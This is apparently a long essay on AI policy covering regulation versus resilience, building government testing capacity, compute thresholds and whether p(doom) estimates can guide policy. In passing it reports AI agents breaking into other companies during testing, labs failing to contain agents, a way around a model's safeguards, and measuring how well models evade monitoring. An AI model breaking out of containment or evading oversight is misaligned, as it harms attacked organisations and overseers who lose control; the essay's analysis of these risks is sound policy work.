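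Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later. They argued that regulations of this kind are extraordinary and need an unusually strong justification. An intervention becomes more extraordinary the more of these marks it has:

- It restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has shown that the harm is real.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
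- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

On this scale, they consider voluntary testing before release mild, controls on chip exports modest, and licensing every capable model far more extraordinary. They ask people who favour restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

The MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a model's release, has the test's first two marks but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. In June, the Commerce Secretary restricted exports of two Anthropic models after somebody reported a way around their safeguards, then lifted the restrictions within three weeks. That response came closer to having all three marks. Aspen Digital notes that Anthropic later tested the same method on less capable commercial models, which raised doubts about whether the restrictions had been effective.

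The second mark fits misuse much better than loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, no criminal had directed them. OpenAI was responsible, and it was also the company that a rule would have restricted. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, requiring laboratories to contain their agents is less extraordinary than limiting what they can sell.

#### Encryption and bomb instructions

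Their main historical warning comes from the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. The government also proposed that all encryption include a way in for the authorities, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The courts and the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

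In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

The encryption controls did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the weak encryption that the old rules had required in exported products. But encryption mostly protects people, and nobody can kill thousands with it, so the precedent is weak evidence about technologies that could. The bomb bill is better evidence for ordinary policymaking, because legislators narrowed a sweeping ban to cover the people responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention a counterexample, in which a wave of bombings after the invention of dynamite helped bring about wider federal surveillance,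 which Americans accepted.

### How the position moved in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had barely discussed self-improving AI because it would not change their conclusions. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A drug that an AI designed in a day would still have to go through clinical trials.

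By July 2026, Narayanan had added a condition to the claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought that no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everybody out of work.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first item on its agenda is measuring progress towards AI self-improvement. In their early tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The researchers see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks where success is easy to check.

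They also called AI "transformative", which is a smaller change than it sounds because the 2025 essay had used the same word for electricity. The larger change is that they now treat self-improvement as a question to settle by experiment.

Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. The first, which they call technological determinism, expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle. They put many AI executives in this camp, along with critics of the industry who focus on slowing AI's progress. The second camp treats existing professions and procedures as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. If a determinist says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, someone in the second camp will answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but they ask how to make them faster. Their account is a little unfair to the AI Futures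 Project, which has discussed diffusion at length, but it makes clear that "ordinary policymaking" includes serious reform of institutions.

### Forecasts behind the advice

The case for ordinary policymaking and resilience also depends on forecasts. Governments can safely concentrate on how people use AI only if its effects arrive slowly enough to manage. The case against nonproliferation rests on the forecast that powerful models will soon be widely available whatever governments do. If rivals needed ten years to catch up with the leading companies, restrictions would provide a decade of safety.

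The second forecast has better evidence than most predictions about AI. Britain's AI Security Institute judged in 2026 that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was four to seven months behind the leading models, and evaluators can repeat the measurement for each new model. But if AI speeds up AI research, the leading companies could extend their lead by using models that nobody else has, and even a six-month lead would mean a larger difference in ability. The forecast therefore depends partly on the question about self-improvement that Kapoor and colleagues now consider open.

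They can answer that most of their advice would still be sound if their forecast were wrong. Reporting failures, screening DNA orders and protecting hospital computers make sense under almost any forecast. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens rejects the essay as a whole but accepts that the essay's conclusions about resilience may be right. This defense does not cover open releases, because a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

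### Harms that may outrun adaptation

Some harms might leave no time to adapt. One example is a catastrophe caused by AI acting against the intentions of its developers and users. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help establish whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this to early March 2020, when some people considered a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof would have used up the time available to prepare.

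The 2025 essay argues that defences against human attackers would also work against a rogue AI. It also argues that organisations would not trust a system with important work until it had proved reliable at lesser tasks, but it does not recommend ignoring the danger.

The July break-in is evidence for both sides. OpenAI was still testing the agents and nobody had decided to trust them with anything outside the test, so the harm came from development, which Narayanan and Kapoor had treated as less important than deployment. But the response to the attack supports their view of open models. Aspen Digital reports that when Hugging Face, the company that was attacked and a host of AI models, investigated, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests for help, so it ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face could recover and learn from the attack, which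 nobody could do after an extinction.

### Whether governments can deliver resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government has to do a lot to build resilience. Congress has to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies have to act. They think decades of added procedures and veto points have left the US government bad at this kind of work. Restrictions are tempting by comparison, because a president can impose them quickly on a few companies.

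The American response to Mythos followed this pattern. An executive order in June set up voluntary government reviews of new models and told the federal cybersecurity agency to help essential services obtain defensive tools. Aspen Digital judges that the government nevertheless prioritised restricting models over helping defenders. In July the administration announced a clearinghouse for software flaws, but it was unclear how this would help organisations that could not afford repairs.

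Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking for every later technology as well. They add that a country relying mainly on restrictions would be poorly protected if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train. Strict nonproliferation would also need capable officials to inspect data centres, judge new models and negotiate with China. These are good reasons not to rely on restrictions alone, but they do not show that resilience measures will be ready in time. Restrictions and resilience can work together for a few months at a time, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

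## The case for building government capacity before choosing rules

A government can test an AI model before release only if it already employs people who know how to do it. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should hire such people now and give them the powers they need, while putting off most decisions about what to restrict. Optionality means keeping future choices open by building the ability to act before deciding how to act. The proposal is radical because they want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on building that ability.

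Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group. A colleague, Mackenzie Arnold, had outlined the idea in a 2025 talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The institute's announcement of the essay, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), acknowledges that some safety measures hold back innovation but argues that others would increase safety without hindering it much.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

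- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how society could best gain the benefits and limit the risks.
- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology arrives.

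The first assumption is a forecast, and Winter and Bullock do not defend it. But it is much less specific than a predicted date, and people who put the chance at 10 per cent can accept it as readily as those who say 60. The last assumption applies the lead-time argument for early action to staff and institutions.

### Objections to the market and to precaution

AI companies have their own reasons to want competent regulators. Almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes comparably important in war, governments will step in sooner or later. An unprepared government is likely to do it clumsily. Winter and Bullock do have some sympathy for libertarian writers who want governments to enforce existing laws, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise leave AI alone. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from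 air pollution that reactors would have prevented.

Winter and Bullock also reject the strict precautionary principle, which would forbid a technology until its developers proved it safe, because it ignores the harm that regulation can do. Restricting research in democracies might leave the field to authoritarian states, and capable AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They start instead from the observation that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, though they admit that this rule of thumb is almost as rough as the precautionary one.

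The third approach they criticize is "anticipatory governance", by which they mean predicting a technology's course and regulating it in advance. Guston and other supporters of anticipatory governance explicitly reject prediction, so the criticism doesn't apply to them. It does apply to laws like the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made manufacturers of digital audio recorders pay royalties and build in copy protection. People were soon copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover.

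Winter and Bullock argue that a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify a policy's cost a thousand times over. Stakes that large could also justify giving up some innovation. They avoid this conclusion by doubting that restrictions would make a catastrophe less likely, a causal claim that the rest of their argument does not establish. Someone convinced that a slowdown would reduce the danger has no reason to stop at building capacity.

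### What governments would build

Many of the proposed measures would give governments better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially send a government agency more sensitive details, such as internal test results. The Biden administration proposed a confidential reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once companies were reporting, independent auditors could check whether the companies' safety plans were adequate and were being followed.

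Employees often know about a danger before any regulator does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, adds protection for people who warn of catastrophic risks, but only if their job includes managing such risks. Dangerous conduct may also be legal. Winter and Bullock think Anthropic could probably have legally released Claude Mythos Preview without warning, despite the model's skill at finding software flaws. They support a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if no one has broken a law. Federal law already protects railway workers who report hazards.

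Winter and Bullock want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, a firm legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart receives roughly ten times as much. Both have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more than any government, so they also suggest a reserve corps of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

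Security matters because a government that later decided to restrict a dangerous system would achieve little if a foreign state had already stolen it. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Winter and Bullock propose detailed standards for protecting weights. The standards would be voluntary, but companies would have to meet them to get federal grants or contracts.

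Deregulation can close off options too. A 2025 proposal in Congress would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the lost state laws soon. Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually override some state ones, but only after Congress has decided what the federal rules are.

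### What opposing forecasters agree on

People who otherwise disagree sharply about AI support these measures. In July 2025, researchers with opposing views spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought together people from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams to write a joint statement, which Asterisk published that November.

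Both sides wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believed their systems were safe. They wanted independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They thought governments should employ enough technical experts to follow the industry and evaluate models, especially where national security was at stake. Both agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.

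The most specific worry both sides shared was that a company might automate AI research and make rapid progress in secret. They disagreed about how far such progress could go, but both concluded that governments should watch for it and that the public should learn quickly about new capabilities and safety incidents.

They still disagreed about what would follow if AI came to match the best humans at nearly everything. The *AI 2027* group expected other means of control to fail unless researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor had more confidence in those other means. The statement therefore supports building capacity without settling how much power regulators should eventually have.

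One of their shared forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful because AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures by the end of 2026. None of the shared recommendations depended on that forecast, so doubts about it are no reason to abandon them.

### Choosing a policy without agreeing on a forecast

Robust decision-making is a formal method for finding policies that do reasonably well across many futures. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for problems on which experts cannot agree about the probabilities. Planners using this method start with a proposed policy, simulate how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and search for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again. Planners usually settle on a forecast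 instead and look for the best policy under it.

RAND researchers tested the long-term plan of a water agency in a dry, fast-growing region east of Los Angeles. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, less of the rain soaked into the ground, and supplies from elsewhere shrank, all at the same time. The agency did not have to settle how likely that combination was. It could start with the cheaper improvements, watch for those conditions, and invest more if they appeared.

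The method often compares policies by regret, which is the loss a policy leads to in a given future minus the smallest loss any available policy could have achieved there. The following example applies this to a government facing a possible AI endpoint, using illustrative numbers and arbitrary units of loss.

| Policy | Loss if the endpoint comes within ten years | Loss if it does not | Largest regret |
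|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 45 | 3 | 15 |
| Build capacity that proves slow to use | 80 | 3 | 50 |

Suppose first that capacity works as intended, and let p be the probability that the endpoint comes within ten years. The expected loss is 20 + 10p from restricting now, 100p from waiting, and 3 + 42p from building capacity. Waiting is best if p is below about 5 per cent, restricting is best if it is above about 53 per cent, and building capacity is best in between. A legislator who puts the chance at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent should therefore both build capacity, and most disputes over the forecast do not affect the choice. Kokotajlo, whose median for AI matching top humans was 2030 at the time of the joint statement, would be above this range and should prefer restriction.

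If capacity proves slow to use, its expected loss rises to 3 + 77p, and it is the best choice only when p is between about 13 and 25 per cent. In that case, the first legislator should wait and the second should restrict. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret also changes. When capacity works as intended, its largest regret is 15, compared with 20 for restriction. When it is slow, its largest regret is 50, so a government that wanted to limit its worst mistake would restrict now.

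How quickly a government could use its new capacity can therefore matter more than small disagreements about when the endpoint will arrive. On these numbers, restriction is the safer choice by the regret standard if the loss under capacity exceeds 50, and capacity is not the best choice at any probability if that loss exceeds about 90.

The table also assumes that restriction works fairly well. If rivals carried on with the research and the loss under restriction were 60, capacity that worked as intended would do better than restriction in both futures. Winter and Bullock's case therefore depends as much on their doubts about restrictions as on their uncertainty about AI.

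### Tying a safeguard to a capability

Once a government can measure AI capabilities, it can make some decisions in advance. An if-then commitment ties a safeguard to an observed capability. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer must prevent the public from getting that help and protect the weights from theft. Someone who thinks such a model is decades away can accept this rule because it requires little of developers until the model exists.

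Companies have used rules of this kind voluntarily. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, though it had not shown that the model could. A rule that requires certainty may take effect too late, so whoever writes it has to decide how much doubt about a model's safety should trigger it.

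They also have to decide what to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI laboratories adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss means a more capable base model. A laboratory would promise not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

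Anthropic's chief science officer answered him in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Pretraining loss can therefore be a poor guide to capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

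A limit on pretraining loss alone would have missed those gains. Kaplan also warned that such a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety problems. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new AI. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. That would give a fuller picture, but the evaluators would need skills that few governments have.

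### The forecast inside a compute threshold

Laws already use a simpler measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

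According to a California Legislature analysis, SB 53's supporters reasoned that companies whose training runs exceeded the law's computing threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models. The threshold was a sensible way to identify those companies in 2025, but fixing it in law also relies on a forecast that the models worth regulating will continue to need at least that much computation.

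In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital reported. Some of these models had set new records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms, which let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and with fewer than the European threshold of 10²⁵ after roughly 15 months.

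SB 53 may still cover some Claude models despite the disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models might well have used more. Nesov added that the damage to such agreements depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require, which the disclosure does not reveal.

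Anthropic would remain a "frontier developer" under SB 53 if even one of its models exceeded the law's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to National Law Review, the term covers anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. But developers have to publish a transparency report only when they release a model above the threshold, so they could release an advanced model below it without one. A company that kept all its models below the threshold would avoid the law's duties entirely, however capable the models were.

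Earlier critics mostly worried that thresholds would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning predicted that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more unremarkable models will exceed a fixed threshold, even as efficient developers keep some of the most capable models below it.

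On 30 November, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks criticised a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs as a burden on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put leading models at around 10²⁷. A low threshold need not hurt small companies if the law also considers company size. In June, Anthropic (2026) had recommended covering developers that exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

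#### Who can change the number

Winter and Bullock want legislatures to leave such definitions to agencies, which can revise them faster. Their example is SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and equipment, but the $100 million threshold would still have looked badly outdated.

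An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later Assembly analysis shows that amendments removed that power and left the Department of Technology to recommend changes to legislators each year. Legislators would have to pass a new law to lower the threshold.

The EU made its threshold easier to correct. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the company can contest this, and the European Commission can change the number or designate a model below it. However, the AI Act still regulates individual models, which makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating it as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training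 compute, but this is another compute threshold with the same weakness.

Compute still has one great advantage over tests of a model's abilities, because a company can estimate it before training begins. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for using it but already advised regulators to update the numbers and add other measures. A threshold does the least harm when a competent agency uses it as a first filter to decide where to look. Without such an agency, legislators have to rely on the number itself.

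### Captured, unused or late

Critics can object that companies will capture any agency that governments build. In October 2026, journalists obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had written. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, but there they determine what companies must plan for and report.

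The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and argues that it misses the central problem. Congress will rely on companies for technical drafting when it has too few experts of its own, so a lack of capacity also invites capture. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it, but stopped funding the office in 1995.

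Politicians can capture an agency too. In July, a reader of AI Frontiers pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which made it harder to build an expert staff. Winter and Bullock take the danger of government abuse seriously and deliberately left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to them to misuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. Officials already had those powers, and refusing to fund model testing would not take them away, while a reporting rule or a testing laboratory gives a president much less power to abuse.

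Another objection is that governments may never use the capacity. If AI progress stalls, most of it will have been unnecessary, which Winter and Bullock accept as the price of insurance. It would be far worse if evaluators found a serious danger and nobody acted. In October 2019, an international index ranked the United States first in the world for its readiness for epidemics, and more than a million Americans then died of Covid. If-then commitments reduce the risk of inaction by letting legislators decide beforehand what a test result will require, but a later government may still repeal the commitment or dispute the result.

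The hardest objection is that capacity may come too late. If institutions take years to build, as Winter and Bullock assume, and the endpoint is near, a government starting now will not finish in time. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would take effect 18 months later, in the summer of 2028, after Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's software engineers.

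Some capacity can be built sooner. Britain set up an AI taskforce in 2023, and by May 2024 the institute that grew out of it had published test results for five leading models. A well-funded team can evidently start testing within about a year, although Britain's institute had no legal power to make companies cooperate. Testing also has dangers. LawAI (2026) listed the British institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. Evaluators who work with dangerous systems need secure facilities, which take money and time to build.

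A government that doubts it can act quickly enough could restrict AI temporarily while it builds capacity, under a law that expires unless legislators renew it. Winter and Bullock warn that rules tend to outlast the reasons for them, and an expiry date only partly solves that problem. In 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made 14 of them permanent.

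## Whether a probability of catastrophe can justify public policy

How strictly a government should regulate AI depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. People in the field call a personal estimate of that chance "p(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for calculating it, and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned chances of about 10 to 25 per cent in interviews, and their companies continued developing AI.

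In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, or to companies using one privately. But they think that no forecaster can justify such an estimate to a sceptic, and that a government needs a justification before it restricts people. A reader can accept the first claim and still reject the second.

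### Three ways to support a probability

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have crashed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. A forecaster cannot learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligent system or keep control of it.

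A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Some forecasters have tried to use the computing power of the human brain to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates weak, and the method doesn't address whether people would lose control of such AI.

Forecasters can also split a catastrophe into steps, but they still have to supply a probability for each one. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes how this method misled the election forecaster Nate Silver in 2015. Silver gave Donald Trump a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, or about 2 per cent overall. Trump's nomination alone does not refute that forecast, but Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low. A candidate strong enough to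 survive one stage was probably more likely than average to survive the next.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on judgement, and they differ enormously. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among superforecasters, who have proven records on shorter-range questions, was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

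The wording of the question can matter even more. titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance of human extinction from AI. Researchers later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million. In a population of 8 billion, the original answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the later one about 270. These respondents were not experts, and experts' estimates might move less, but a government could not base policy on a number this sensitive to wording.

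### Why asteroids are easier

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, even though nobody has ever seen one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises and extend that relationship to larger asteroids. They use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk is the expected frequency of impacts above that size.

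The method works because the same physics governs large and small asteroids. But titotal points out that the chance of extinction also depends on whether people could deflect the asteroid, for which there is no reliable data. NASA changed the orbit of a small, harmless asteroid in 2022, but one success provides little data.

A long record of smaller events is not enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without a theory behind it. Researchers found a regular relationship between the size and frequency of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. As an exercise, titotal extended the relationship to an attack that killed everyone and got a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, then warned readers not to take the result seriously. The calculation assumed that the relationship continued in a straight line far beyond any recorded attack, and a very slight downward curve would have made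 the result a thousand times smaller. The containment failures at AI laboratories in 2026 give researchers some small cases to study, but far fewer than 13,000, and the AI systems keep changing.

### Finding out which forecaster to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster who cannot explain a probability of a rare disaster cannot justify it by pointing to a good track record. Suppose forecasters F and G answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95 per cent chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

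The logarithmic result follows because F and G rarely disagree. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. F and G give different answers to only a fraction ε of the questions, or one in a hundred, and on those questions F's expected advantage averages about ε/4, or 0.0025. Its average advantage over all the questions is therefore about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different sets of questions, so either may get an easier set. The effect of this luck on their average scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. Ignoring constant factors, F's advantage becomes visible when 1/√N falls to about ε². That gives N = 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Including the constants raises this to about two billion.

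If F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they get identical scores on 99 questions in every hundred. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of only about ε/2, or 0.005, per question. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of finishing ahead, the average advantage must be about 1.645 times the random error in the average:

0.000025 = 1.645 × 0.005/√N

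This gives an N of roughly 108,000, about a thousandth of the original figure but still more questions than any tournament offers.

A tester could do much better by asking only about events to which G gives 1 per cent and F gives less. By the same calculation, about 1,100 such questions would be enough. G would expect 11 of the events to happen and F five or six. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far in calling this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". But the events would have to come from subjects such as elections, markets and the weather, and a forecaster who judges those well may have no special insight into extinction caused by AI.

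They also argue that scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high answers. Under the logarithmic score, someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone who finds 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent equally plausible does best by reporting the average, about 5 per cent. That figure doesn't show how uncertain the person is, but it is the right one to use in an expected-value calculation, so the incentive is not necessarily a fault.

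### What a government owes the people it restricts

The political half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the release of open models, for example, it should be able to explain why to the companies and users who lose by it. Telling them that some experts guessed a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would be a weak explanation.

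In political philosophy, a coercive law is publicly justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. Most versions of this requirement consider what people would accept if they were better informed and reasoned well, so no one can veto a law out of ignorance or stubbornness. Many supporters add a presumption in favour of liberty. The philosopher Stanley Benn put the burden of justification on whoever interferes with another person.

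If the principle applied strictly to factual disputes, it would block much ordinary regulation. People who sincerely reject climate science, for example, could veto limits on emissions. Philosophers developed the principle mainly for disagreements about religion and morality, and they dispute how far it covers disagreements about facts.

Some versions of the principle also allow people to support the same law for different reasons. One voter may want companies to protect their model weights because they worry about superintelligence, and another because they worry about industrial espionage, and neither has to accept the other's forecast. Reporting rules and whistleblower protections can win support in the same way. A ban on training more capable models is harder to justify because the main reason for it is to prevent the disputed catastrophe.

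In its usual form, the principle does not forbid governments from letting companies endanger everyone. As Barrett and Schmidt state it, the principle prohibits governments from enforcing laws they cannot justify to all reasonable people, but does not require them to enforce the laws they can justify. A government that leaves AI companies alone coerces nobody, so under the principle it owes no justification, even to people who reasonably think the companies may kill them.

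That seems to favor the companies too much. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers believe people have a right not to be subjected to a risk of harm. If so, a company that builds a dangerous system is interfering with other people, and Benn's burden falls on the company. But the right cannot cover every risk, since anyone who drives to work puts others in some danger. Smith observes that attempts to define the right face well-known puzzles. If it covers only large risks, whether it applies to the company depends again on the disputed probability.

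Governments can also use their power to remove regulation. The 2025 proposal in Congress to suspend most state AI laws would have used federal power to remove protections that some voters wanted. Anyone who applies the principle to restrictions should also ask for a justification of such proposals, and the claim that the risk is negligible is as open to dispute as the claim that it is 10 per cent.

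### Where Pascal's wager stops applying

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile, because the reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor find similar reasoning in arguments that, like Bostrom's, count everyone who might ever live. A government that reasoned this way could be persuaded to spend its whole budget on preventing almost any imagined disaster.

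The objection works against arguments that need an astronomical loss to make up for a vanishingly small probability, but not against a risk of 1 to 10 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of killing everybody alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future people, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent amounts to about 30 million. Governments routinely act on much smaller probabilities. American nuclear regulators, for instance, use a benchmark of one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to a reactor core.

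Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. They write that even a 1 per cent risk of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications, including considering a halt to AI development. They therefore think it is very important that the estimates are not based on a sound method.

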